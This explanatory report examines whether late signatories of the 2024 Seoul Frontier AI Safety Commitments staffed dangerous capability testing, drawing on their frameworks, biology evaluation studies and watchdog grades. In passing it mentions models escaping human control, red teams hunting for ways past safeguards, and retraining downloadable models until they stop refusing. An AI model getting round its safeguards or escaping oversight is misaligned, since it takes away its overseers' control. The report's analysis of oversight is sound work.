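# Did the Seoul AI safety signatories build their own evaluation teams?

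## What the companies promised in Seoul and what the testing requires

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises about how companies will handle the most severe risks of their most capable AI models. The British and South Korean governments announced them on behalf of sixteen companies on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. Four more joined in February 2025. Each company agreed to assess its models for severe risks, decide in advance how much risk would be too much, and publish a safety framework explaining how it does both.

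The risks include a model helping someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure, and a model escaping human control. Checking for them requires specialists to run dangerous capability evaluations, which test a model's ability to cause or assist severe harm. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the summit, and the other seventeen signatories had not. Whether those seventeen later hired specialists is harder to establish than whether they published frameworks, because companies post frameworks on their websites but seldom say who carries them out.

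### The signatories

Seoul was the second in a series of international summits, between Britain's at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and France's in Paris in February 2025. The Paris summit was the deadline for companies to publish their frameworks "where they have not done so already", according to the UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).

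That proviso covered three companies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models, names their documents: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Every other signatory is a late adopter, meaning it had published no framework for severe AI risks before the Seoul summit. The late adopters include the four companies that joined after the summit, which MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai. The change log of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) dates their addition to 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

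| Home country | Framework before Seoul | Late adopters, signed May 2024 | Late adopters, signed February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic, Google (Google DeepMind), OpenAI | Amazon, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| China | | Zhipu.ai | 01.ai, MiniMax |
| South Korea | | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
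| Canada | | Cohere | |
| France | | Mistral AI | |

The seventeen have little in common. Nvidia mainly designs chips, Magic is a Californian start-up that wants to automate coding and research, and the Technology Innovation Institute is an Abu Dhabi research body that gives its language models away. "Late" refers only to when a framework was published, and a company may have tested its models for years without publishing one. In the Seoul press release, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, traced his company's work on safe AI back to 2016. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts nine of the seventeen as having published a framework by December 2025.

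### What the text requires of a company's staff

The commitments consist of a preamble and eight numbered clauses, which AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduces in full. The preamble comes nearest to a promise of in-house testing, committing the companies to "internal and external red-teaming" of their models for severe and novel threats. Red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find out how it fails. "Internal" presumably means that the company does some of this itself, but the text sets no minimum. A few engineers who spend an afternoon trying to get dangerous instructions out of a chatbot would arguably satisfy the commitment, and so might contractors working under the company's direction. Red-teaming is also only part of testing. A red team often looks for a way past a model's safeguards, whereas a capability evaluation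 measures how much the model could help someone who had already got past them.

Under clause I, the companies promise to assess a model's risks before they deploy it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should consider results from both internal and external evaluations, again as appropriate. So they have to assess the risks, but each company can choose who does it. In clause V, they promise to keep investing in their ability to assess risks, define thresholds and judge whether safeguards work. The clause doesn't specify an amount or a kind of spending, so a company could meet it by hiring, buying more outside testing or paying for research.

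Clause VI matters most for staffing. The companies promise to develop and review their internal governance, "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to carry out the earlier clauses. Roles imply people, but a role can be a tenth of somebody's job, and each company decides what resources are sufficient. A firm with forty evaluators and a firm with one policy manager and a consultancy contract could both claim to comply, and an outsider couldn't tell from the text which of them was wrong.

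Clause VIII requires companies to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing their models. A company may therefore involve no outsiders, as long as it says so. Together with clause I, this allows a company to do all the testing itself, leave it all to outsiders, or combine the two.

No clause requires a team, a headcount or in-house evaluations. Clause II does require companies to monitor how close their models come to a threshold. In practice, doing that year after year may well take some employees who understand the subject, but the signatories did not promise to have them.

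The scope is narrower still because the text covers only "frontier" models, which it defines as highly capable general-purpose systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Taken literally, this includes only the few companies in the lead at any moment. A signatory whose best model is a year behind the leaders can argue that it has nothing to test, though it has still promised to publish a framework. Most of the late adopters could make this argument, and for the smaller ones it is not obviously a bad one.

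The Seoul text has no equivalent of a later pledge in which companies explicitly agreed to form a team to monitor model safety. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported in December 2026 that six companies, including Meta, Nvidia and xAI's owner SpaceX, had agreed with the White House to form this internal team and hire an external auditor, both by the end of that month. That pledge is also voluntary, and monitoring safety need not mean running dangerous capability evaluations, but it treats the team and the external auditor as separate obligations.

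### How an evaluation works

Biology is the clearest example because its tests are relatively mature. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer should report about a chemical or biological evaluation and gives specimen answers to show what thorough work looks like. The answers are invented, but they are a fair guide to the scale of the work because the standard drew on comments from 23 experts in government, universities, non-profits and AI companies. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government testing institutes, describes a similar sequence of work for outside evaluators, from choosing objectives through designing a protocol to drawing out the model's abilities.

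Testing begins with a description of the threat: who might do harm, how, and what holds them back today. In one example, a small group with about $15,000, none of whom has more than an undergraduate science degree, wants to make one of the pathogens that the US government controls most tightly. Laboratory technique is assumed to be their main obstacle, so the concern is whether a model can give doctorate-level advice on specialised techniques in a form that a beginner could use.

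With that settled, the evaluators can decide which scores would be reassuring or alarming, and McCaslin and colleagues want them to do so before they see any results. The example uses a cheap multiple-choice test. A score under 60 per cent, the level that science undergraduates reach, is strong evidence that the model lacks the ability. A higher score would lead to more tests, because answering multiple-choice questions is easier than guiding real laboratory work, and so the score is only weak evidence that the model has the ability.

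A developer also needs a test, and can write its own or use an existing one. A common choice is the Virology Capabilities Test, 279 questions on laboratory methods and troubleshooting that virology experts developed and reviewed. Even a ready-made test leaves decisions to the people who run it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers a run that left out the 172 questions that need images, and gives 21.1 per cent as the accuracy of human experts on the remaining 107. Someone had to decide that the text-only portion was still worth running, and someone has to explain what it means for a model to beat experts who got about four in five questions wrong.

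Questions with free-form answers also need graders. The example in the reporting standard uses five microbiologists with doctorates, three of whom mark each answer without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it. They disagree on 23 per cent of the questions and have to discuss those. A second AI model can mark the answers for less money, but specialists must still check a sample, because automated graders can recognise answers from models in their own family and tend to mark them more generously.

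The evaluators then have to get the model to perform as well as it can, which is called elicitation. Better prompts, access to tools, several attempts at each question and further training can all raise a score. The British AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* treats elicitation as the protection against underestimating a model. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which single techniques of this sort raised a model's performance to the level of considerably bigger models. A model that refuses to answer questions about pathogens will score badly however capable it is, so developers also test a helpful-only model, a version without its trained refusals. But in two biological and chemical tests that OpenAI reported, the version with safeguards scored higher, perhaps because removing the refusals had damaged the model, so it is safer to test both.

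Elicitation takes a lot of labour. For one family of risks, the specimen report lists six full-time researchers working for eight weeks (nearly a year of one person's time), an internal red team that spent 240 hours on ways around the safeguards, and outside specialists who put in another 120 hours.

Someone then has to interpret the result, which can be hard, as two studies from February 2026 show. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), written with co-authors at the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, tested novices on biology problems they solved on a computer. Those with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone. The models alone often did better still, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

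Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied the same question in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Most of them work at Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of the time. Participants had eight weeks to complete tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

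The laboratory trial seems reassuring, and it fits the threat description better than the computer study does, because the description treats laboratory technique as the obstacle. But the researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, and so few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The group with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, a mild hindrance, to 2.62, a serious boost. They caution against using the result as a worst-case estimate, and newer models have since overtaken the mid-2025 models they tested. An evaluator could judge a model dangerous from the computer study alone, or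 safe from the laboratory trial alone. Deciding how much weight to give each study takes someone who knows both virology and how people use these systems.

The last step is the decision on release. Clause IV of the Seoul text commits companies to go ahead only if the remaining risk stays below their thresholds. In practice, someone has to take the finding to whoever sets the launch date, defend it against people who want to ship the product, and have the standing to delay the launch. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to disclose how long they allowed for interpreting results before deployment, because a finding that arrives just before a launch will not change much.

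### What a company can buy

Companies can buy much of this work. Specialist firms write question sets, and expert networks supply graders by the hour. A laboratory trial is probably easier to buy than to set up in-house, since few software companies have a biosafety laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI developers set up to work together on safety, helped fund the Active Site trial. Government institutes also test models. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a team, built up since November 2023, that is among the largest of its kind in the world.

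One weakness of bought tests is timing. The last session of the Active Site trial took place in August 2025, and the results appeared the following February. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models while the trial was still running. A company can use a trial like that to inform its general view of the risk, but not to decide whether to launch a particular model within days.

Outsiders can do elicitation well, sometimes better than the developer's own staff, but only with the access the developer chooses to give. Someone inside the company has to produce the helpful-only version, because the training that removes refusals requires the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model. The tests during training mentioned in clause I require people who can access unfinished versions as they appear.

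Choosing the threat, setting the threshold and deciding on release are the hardest parts for a company to outsource. It can pay for advice on each, but a consultant cannot stop a launch, and a company with nobody qualified to read the consultant's report cannot tell a sound result from a botched one. A serious programme therefore needs at least a few employees who know the subject well enough to commission tests, question the answers and argue with the product side. Companies that train new frontier models every few months need many more, because the work starts again with each model.

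### What a team looks like from outside

Companies rarely publish staff numbers for this work, so the evidence has to come from traces a working team would leave, four of which are useful.

- A named team with a leader. Job advertisements, author lists and staff profiles can confirm that it exists. The name alone is weak evidence, because a "safety" team may work on content moderation or policy.
- Tests beyond public benchmarks. An engineer who knows no virology can run a published question set. New tasks, trials with human participants and detailed elicitation need specialists, though these may be contractors, so it matters who designed the test.
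- Reports that recur from one release to the next. A company can buy a single thorough model card, the report published alongside a model. A series that uses comparable methods, and corrects earlier mistakes, suggests people who stayed.
- A say in release decisions. The best evidence is a case in which test results delayed a launch or added safeguards to it. A written procedure that names who receives the results and who can block a release is worth something, but less.

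A company that shows none of these may still have a team. Clause VII of the commitments lets signatories withhold information from the public if releasing it would increase risk, or if its commercial sensitivity is out of proportion to the public benefit, and share it privately with governments instead. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) reports that several developers already give many details of their evaluations to outside bodies such as national AI safety institutes, and calls for more of that detail to be public. Some of the secrecy is justified, because a full account of a bioweapons test could help people trying to make such weapons. McCaslin and colleagues accept these omissions if an independent body confirms that it has seen the missing material.

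None of those reasons applies to the fact that a team exists. Disclosing that a company employs a dozen evaluators under a named head gives an attacker no useful information, and it helps the company recruit and deal with regulators. Silence is therefore some evidence that a company has no team, and it is stronger evidence if the company publishes long reports on every model than if it publishes almost nothing.

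## Three answers to whether the late adopters built teams

Some of the late adopters say they can now test for severe risks, and they point to named teams and long test reports. Watchdogs and expert reviewers mostly think the companies produced documents faster than they built teams. A third view is that a company doesn't need its own testers, either because outsiders test better or because its models are too weak to be worth testing. Each answer could be true of some of the seventeen companies, but probably none is true of all of them.

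### The companies built real capacity

Meta has made the fullest public case. Its blog post *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (April 2026) announced a stricter version of the company's framework and described "extensive safety evaluations" of Muse Spark, its flagship model, conducted before and after Meta added safeguards. Meta also promised a new series of reports that would include where its evaluations fell short. The first report has more than fifty pages on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

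Meta also said, in a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on their safety practices, that a "Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team" and an "AI Security Team" do the work. The survey also asked for the number of full-time technical staff, which Meta didn't give.

The case assumes that a company cannot fake work of this depth. Somebody had to run the tests, and some of the results were unflattering. Meta concluded that Muse Spark without its safeguards met the company's own "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A company that only wanted a document to show governments would have had little reason to publish that.

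Someone must have run the tests, but they may not have been employees. Meta told the Future of Life Institute that outside firms, including Deloitte and SecureBio, had worked on its biological threat models, experiment design and interpretation of results. Those are close to the parts of the job that are riskiest for a company to outsource completely. Meta may have had a strong team that took advice or a thin one that bought most of its expertise, and the length of the report is consistent with either.

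Z.ai, which signed in Seoul as Zhipu.ai, reported a "Safety Center" with ten or more full-time technical staff. But it described their work as product safety, such as building filters for harmful requests and stopping users from getting around the model's refusals. That work is useful, but it is different from measuring how much the model could help someone make a weapon.

### The documents ran ahead of the people

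The second answer starts from cost. A handful of people can write a framework in a few months, but a team needs salaries, computing power and enough authority to delay a product, year after year. A company gets most of the credit when it publishes the document. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, an early reaction on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that people talked about which companies had a plan and hardly looked at what the plans said or whether companies followed them. If that is right, a company had a much stronger reason to publish a framework than to hire a team.

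The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog, checked the sixteen original signatories soon after the Paris deadline and found that most of them, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met every part of the promise. In its press release, it warned against letting companies profit from "the reputational benefits of safety promises" that they do not keep. The test was demanding, since a company could fail it over a single missing element, and it came very early. It also provides little direct evidence about staff.

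The Future of Life Institute made the more direct claim in July 2026, when it reported "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI and told the company to build one. Its reviewers also found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to a release decision. The two findings are consistent, since a company has little use for evaluators if it doesn't act on their results. The institute concluded that companies across the industry were publishing fuller frameworks, but that these had "weak teeth".

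This account fits xAI better than it fits Mistral or Z.ai. The Future of Life Institute lists both as having published no framework, so neither can have published one before building a team. Z.ai is the reverse case, with ten or more safety engineers but no framework.

The pledge that six companies made to the White House in December 2026 is weak evidence for the second answer. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord behind it, a plan for internal controls and independent audits that the same six had signed in September. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the pledge to "form an internal team", which, read literally, suggests that the six had no such team. But OpenAI agreed to the same words, and it had already told the Future of Life Institute about groups working on preparedness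 and dangerous capability evaluations. The wording therefore cannot show which of the six had no team before the pledge.

### How the AI Safety Index works

Much of the second answer depends on how the Future of Life Institute assigns grades in its AI Safety Index. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. It publishes the index about twice a year, and the Summer 2026 edition is the fourth.

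It graded nine companies: Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. It chose them by their rank on a public model leaderboard, their continued investment in new models, and the need to include North America, Europe and Asia. Only Meta, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai are late adopters. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not sign in Seoul. It did not grade the other thirteen late adopters, which include Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia.

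The institute's staff collect evidence, mostly from model cards, policies, research papers and news reports. In April 2026 they also emailed each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. The staff sort the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains and pass it to seven outside reviewers, who are professors and governance specialists. This edition uses evidence up to 3 June 2026.

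| Domain | Indicators | What they cover, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Dangerous capability evaluations, elicitation, outside testing |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Identifying, analysing, treating and governing risks |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling far more capable AI |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection of whistleblowers |
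| Information sharing | 10 | Published instructions to models, incident reports, lobbying |

Each reviewer gives a company a letter grade, from A to F, for each domain in their field. The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain grades to get the overall grade.

Risk assessment is the domain closest to the question of evaluation teams, and it makes up only a sixth of the overall grade. A company could employ many good evaluators and still do badly because of its lobbying or its treatment of whistleblowers. The reviewers failed xAI on current harms, partly over reports that its Grok chatbot had produced sexual images of children. Those reports are serious, but they don't show whether xAI has an evaluation team. The comments on each domain are more useful than the overall grades for judging staffing.

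None of the 37 indicators counts employees, and only the survey has a direct question about team size. Mistral and xAI did not return it, which was a first for xAI since the index began. So "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" partly reflects xAI's missing response. But the reviewers slightly raised the framework grades of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud for having dedicated safety staff, even though Alibaba Cloud hadn't answered the survey. If xAI had a team worth mentioning, it could easily have said so. The finding is decent evidence, though not proof, that the team was small or absent in mid-2026.

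The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies say and has to assume that official reports are truthful. This favours companies that exaggerate. The institute also acknowledges that it has trouble telling a company that does little from one that discloses little. This hurts companies that keep quiet. Some of the evidence is also old. For example, the reviewers judged xAI's testing on a model card from November 2025.

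The reviewers also weight the indicators within a domain as they see fit, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the reviewers agreed on a D or were split between lenient and harsh grades.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* raised a different concern: the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its worries. Its chair, Max Tegmark, responded to the results by saying that AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff". Two of the indicators concern the institute's own projects or causes and do not measure testing. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and the other records whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

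This probably affects the harshness of the grades more than the underlying record. The evidence sheets cite page numbers in the companies' own reports, so anyone can check whether xAI published a given test. Checking is worthwhile because the index contains mistakes. For example, its summary praises Meta for bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws) that cover catastrophic risks, but the evidence sheet describes bounties limited to privacy and security problems.

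### The company need not employ the testers

The third answer is that some companies have no testers of their own and that this is not a failing. People have defended parts of this argument, but the complete version is a reconstruction.

One version holds that outsiders do the job better. The Future of Life Institute argues that developers have an incentive to choose lenient conditions or play down alarming results, because they control both how they test and what they disclose. The British government's AI Security Institute argues that outside evaluators often have more legitimacy because they are free of that conflict of interest, including when they choose which risks to look at. It adds that government testers bring national-security expertise. Working out who might misuse a model, and how, often requires highly sensitive information about those people, which a start-up can't get by hiring.

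Cost may also support the argument, though this step is a reconstruction. An evaluator who tests many developers' models can reuse the same tools and soon learns what an ordinary result looks like. A company that releases one large model a year would pay its own virologist year-round but have little testing for them to do most of the time.

But the AI Security Institute says that independent evaluations "complement" the developer's own, and that the science is too young for independent evaluations to certify a model as safe. It never says that outside testers can replace a developer's employees. The institute wrote this before February 2025, and the methods have advanced since.

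The other version of the third answer is that a company without a frontier model has nothing to test, because the Seoul commitments cover only frontier models. If a company's model is well behind others already on sale, an attacker would use a better one, so the weaker model adds little danger. This too is a reconstruction, based on the Seoul definition, but the reasoning has parallels in practice. The AI Security Institute concentrated its early tests on systems likely to match or beat the best available. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as the Future of Life Institute summarises it, waives outside evaluation for a model already shown to be comparably safe.

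Both parallels have limits. The AI Security Institute admits that its approach could miss other systems that pose a risk, and showing that a model is comparably safe requires some testing. Comparing a model with better ones can also mislead, because developers control the safeguards on the leading models, whereas anyone can retrain a downloadable model until it stops refusing harmful requests. For some purposes, the second-best model without safeguards is more dangerous than the best model with them.

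Mistral has publicly defended itself on different grounds, telling Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights. It said that its customers decide how to adapt its models and which safety controls to add, and that models open to independent scrutiny are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. This argument has some merit, because an outside evaluator can download an open-weight model and train away its refusals without asking permission. But this scrutiny can begin only after release, when the company can no longer take the model back.

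The third answer also requires that outsiders did the testing. Among the four late adopters in the index, only Meta has disclosed any outside safety testing before release. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned none, and the institute found no public mention of any for Mistral and no details for xAI. Meta also has the best claim to a team of its own, while the other three show little sign of using outsiders in place of their own teams. Thirteen other companies were not graded, and this pattern may not hold for them.

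### Where the answers part

One disagreement is over what the frameworks require of companies. A company that publishes a framework without staff breaks its promise if the framework requires particular people to run particular tests before each release, but it can keep that promise with almost no staff if the framework only describes good intentions. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers lean towards reading the frameworks as descriptions of intentions, since they complained that Meta does not disclose thresholds and that xAI does not name anyone with the authority to decide.

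Another question is how much we can infer about a company's staff from its test record. The first answer assumes that a long report is evidence that employees, rather than contractors, did the testing.

Whether outside evaluators can substitute for an in-house team depends largely on time and access. The AI Security Institute expected its most thorough tests to take several weeks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which have more practice working with outside evaluators than any late adopter, told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access they had given one before release was between two and three weeks.

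The last disagreement is about cause, because even where a company did hire, the Seoul promise may not be the reason. The Future of Life Institute connects the newer frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union, and its reviewers noticed that Meta's attitude to advanced AI changed after a leadership reshuffle. A rough comparison with companies that never signed also casts doubt on the promise's effect. The reviewers credited Alibaba Cloud, which made no commitment in Seoul, for its safety teams, but gave no such credit to Mistral, which signed.

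## Do the frameworks commit anyone to staff the testing?

The frameworks commit companies only loosely to staffing the testing. Nine of the seventeen late adopters have published a safety framework, and all nine describe some internal oversight. Most of the frameworks are clearer about which executive receives the test results than about who produces them. Meta goes furthest, promising that its head of risk will have enough people, money and computing power, but that promise appears in a revision from April 2026, nearly two years after the Seoul summit.

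### Who has published one

In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve signatories with a framework. Three had one before Seoul. The other nine were Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI, although xAI had posted only a draft. Six late adopters had not published one: 01.ai, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Z.ai.

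METR described the remaining two signatories separately. IBM had summarised how it already governed AI but had not provided a framework for severe risks. Samsung had written a safety framework for on-device AI, which runs on the user's own phone or appliance, and could argue that models of that size are far from the frontier.

Nine months later, in December 2025, METR still counted twelve frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) listed the same six companies as having promised a framework but not published one. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no framework from Mistral or Z.ai. It doesn't grade the other four, so the December counts are the best guide for them.

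A stricter or more generous reader could count fewer or more than nine frameworks. The Seoul text requires thresholds, and METR finds capability thresholds in only six of the nine, with none in Cohere's, Naver's or Nvidia's. Excluding those three is a little harsh, because the text also lets a company define its thresholds in other ways, such as by estimated risk. But Cohere's framework is also doubtful for another reason. It deals mainly with malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, and it sets aside nuclear weapons and self-replicating models because Cohere considers the research on them immature. A generous reader would add IBM and Samsung and get eleven, but even then more than a third of the late adopters published nothing.

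At least three of the nine have kept their documents up to date. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is a February revision, Meta replaced its framework in April, and xAI has issued three versions since its draft. Someone at each company is maintaining the document, but that person could be a lawyer rather than someone who tests models.

### What the nine promise about people

The table compares the frameworks on four points. Most quotations come from METR's December 2025 comparison, and some come from Stelling and colleagues. The Meta quotations come from the April 2026 version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The xAI quotations come from its framework of 30 June 2026, except where the table gives an earlier year. A dash means these sources contain no clear clause on the point.

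| Company | Who is responsible for testing or risk | How often | Who decides on release | Where outsiders come in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "The team performing" the evaluations | "on an ongoing basis" | "senior leadership" | — |
| Cohere | — | — | Chief Scientist | "independent third-party penetration testing" |
| G42 | A governance board of four senior officers | "throughout the model lifecycle" | The same board oversees decisions | "annual external audits" |
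| Magic | "Magic's engineering team" | In full once a coding score passes 50 per cent | Leadership and board receive the results | "potentially", as advisers |
| Meta | Director of Alignment and Risk | For each major release | Chief AI Officer | "where appropriate" |
| Microsoft | — | "at least every six months" | "Executive Officers (or their delegates)" | — |
| Naver | "Future AI Center", which discusses risks | "quarterly", as a goal | The board or its risk committee | — |
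| Nvidia | "separate teams tasked with risk management" | — | Risk teams can "intervene" | — |
| xAI | Unnamed "risk owners" | "at least once a year" | — | "may" show red teams unredacted reports (2025) |

Amazon's clause on testers requires the team that runs the evaluations to report any result above a threshold to a senior vice-president, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. This implies that a team exists, but it doesn't require Amazon to maintain one, and contractors could arguably fill the role.

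Magic is more direct, promising that an internal team will develop and run evaluations to give early warning of dangerous abilities, and that an employee will report to the board every quarter. At a start-up, though, the engineers who test the model probably also built it.

Nvidia has the most impressive-sounding wording but does not name the teams it describes. They are said to have "the authority and expertise to intervene" in development schedules and product launches, which is close to what a serious evaluation programme needs. But their work may have little to do with weapons or loss of control. Nvidia's list of risks also includes persuasion and unlawful discrimination, so a team of compliance specialists could fit the description as well as a team of virologists.

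Meta used to leave release decisions to an unnamed "leadership team". Under the new framework, the Director of Alignment and Risk carries out the risk assessments and the Chief AI Officer oversees them. The Chief AI Officer must also ensure that the director has "human, financial, and computational resources" sufficient for state-of-the-art work. No other late adopter promises as explicitly to fund the testing.

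The director's independence is less clear. One passage lets either executive approve a model for deployment, but the section on accountability requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. That section gives the director no power to overrule the Chief AI Officer, who also controls the director's resources. If the two disagree about a launch, the Chief AI Officer's decision seems likely to stand.

### How soon a company would need the staff

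A testing schedule can be better evidence of staffing than a job title. Naver aims to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance increases sixfold. A company could hardly maintain that schedule without some permanent staff. But Naver calls the schedule a "goal", and the structure it describes is mostly for discussing risks and reporting them to the board.

Several other companies do in-depth testing only if a simpler test gives cause for concern. Microsoft runs a lighter assessment at least every six months and a deeper one only if a model shows frontier capabilities. G42 first compares its model with other companies' models on relevant public benchmarks. If its model scores lower than one that evaluators have already found to be below the danger threshold, G42 presumes that its own is below the threshold too. One engineer could probably make that comparison in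 an afternoon.

If its models score above 50 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a public test of programming ability, Magic has to add a full set of dangerous capability evaluations to its policy before it develops them much further or releases them.

This is a reasonable way for a small company to avoid paying specialists to test weak models, but it also means that a company could comply with its framework for years without employing any. Once a model crosses the threshold, the company may struggle to test it quickly, because good evaluators are hard to find at short notice and thorough tests can take weeks. Magic has committed, at least on paper, to stop development if its evaluations aren't ready and not resume until they are.

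The frameworks also differ in how much effort they require once testing starts. METR finds that four of the nine, those of Amazon, G42, Meta and Microsoft, commit to elicitation. Microsoft wants its testers to match the resources of a realistic attacker, which implies much more effort if that attacker is a government than if it is a student with a laptop.

### "Will" and "may"

A promise about staff is only useful if the company cannot easily drop it. Stelling and colleagues compared the wording of successive versions of xAI's framework. In the February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards, and mostly wrote about what it "would" do. By August, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) had dropped that commitment and changed "would" to "may", describing procedures that xAI "may utilize". The same phrase remained in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence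 Framework* (2025), issued on December 31, in which the company also declared that it complied with California's new AI law.

The June 2026 version is firmer. xAI now says that it "will conduct" a full risk assessment at least once a year, and it makes evaluations a condition of public release. But it still says only that it "may" run smaller tests in between, and that it "may" shut down a system that is making a catastrophe more likely.

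Firm wording can still commit a company to very little. Microsoft's executives "will make the final decision" on whether to deploy a model, which guarantees that they sign off but not that the model has been tested well. Some loose wording is sensible, though. Meta involves outside experts "where appropriate", so it doesn't have to hire a virologist to examine a model that only writes captions.

The frameworks are worded most loosely about outsiders. G42 commits to annual external audits of whether it follows its framework, but it seeks outside advice on its capability tests only "as deemed appropriate". Cohere brings in outsiders for penetration testing, in which hired hackers look for security holes, and for some red-teaming. None of the twelve companies with frameworks, including the three early ones, promises to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

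None of the nine companies has clearly committed to using outside evaluators, and most could stop using them without breaking a written promise if they became inconvenient or expensive. This weakens one defence of the late adopters, that a company might reasonably rely on outside evaluators instead of its own staff.

### How watchdogs graded the documents

The Midas Project reached the earliest verdict. The highest grade its Seoul Commitment Tracker gave any of the original sixteen signatories was a B-, for Anthropic, and six got an F. Ten had failed to publicly fulfil at least one component of the commitment. Six had no framework for severe risks, counting IBM and Samsung, so about four companies must have published something and still fallen short.

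The tracker mainly criticized the published frameworks, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's, for having vague and incomplete risk thresholds.

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, went into much more detail. They scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, from 0 per cent for a practice that the company never mentions to 100 per cent. A score of 50 per cent means a decent description with important gaps. They scored "we may consider" lower than "we will". Two researchers did the first round of scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

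The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and grouped them under four headings that count equally: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. They took the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so the standard is deliberately high. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

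| Late adopter | Overall score | Risk governance | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 0% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 50% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 10% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 0% |

G42's lead warrants some caution because SaferAI helped write its framework. The researchers disclose this and publish the quotation and reasoning behind every score, so readers can check whether the scoring was generous.

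The governance scores are the most relevant to staffing. One criterion is whether a company has a central group that coordinates its management of AI risk. Nvidia scored highest, at 50 per cent, for the teams it describes. Naver scored 25 per cent, Magic scored 10, and the other nine companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, scored zero. On reporting risks to senior management, Amazon and G42 each scored 50 per cent, while Cohere and xAI scored zero.

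Seven of the twelve companies, OpenAI and six of the late adopters, scored zero on internal audit. Internal auditors are employees who were not involved in a piece of work and check whether their colleagues did what the company promised. Microsoft scored highest because it subjects its framework to "independent internal audit", though it's unclear whether its auditors would examine the risks or only the paperwork.

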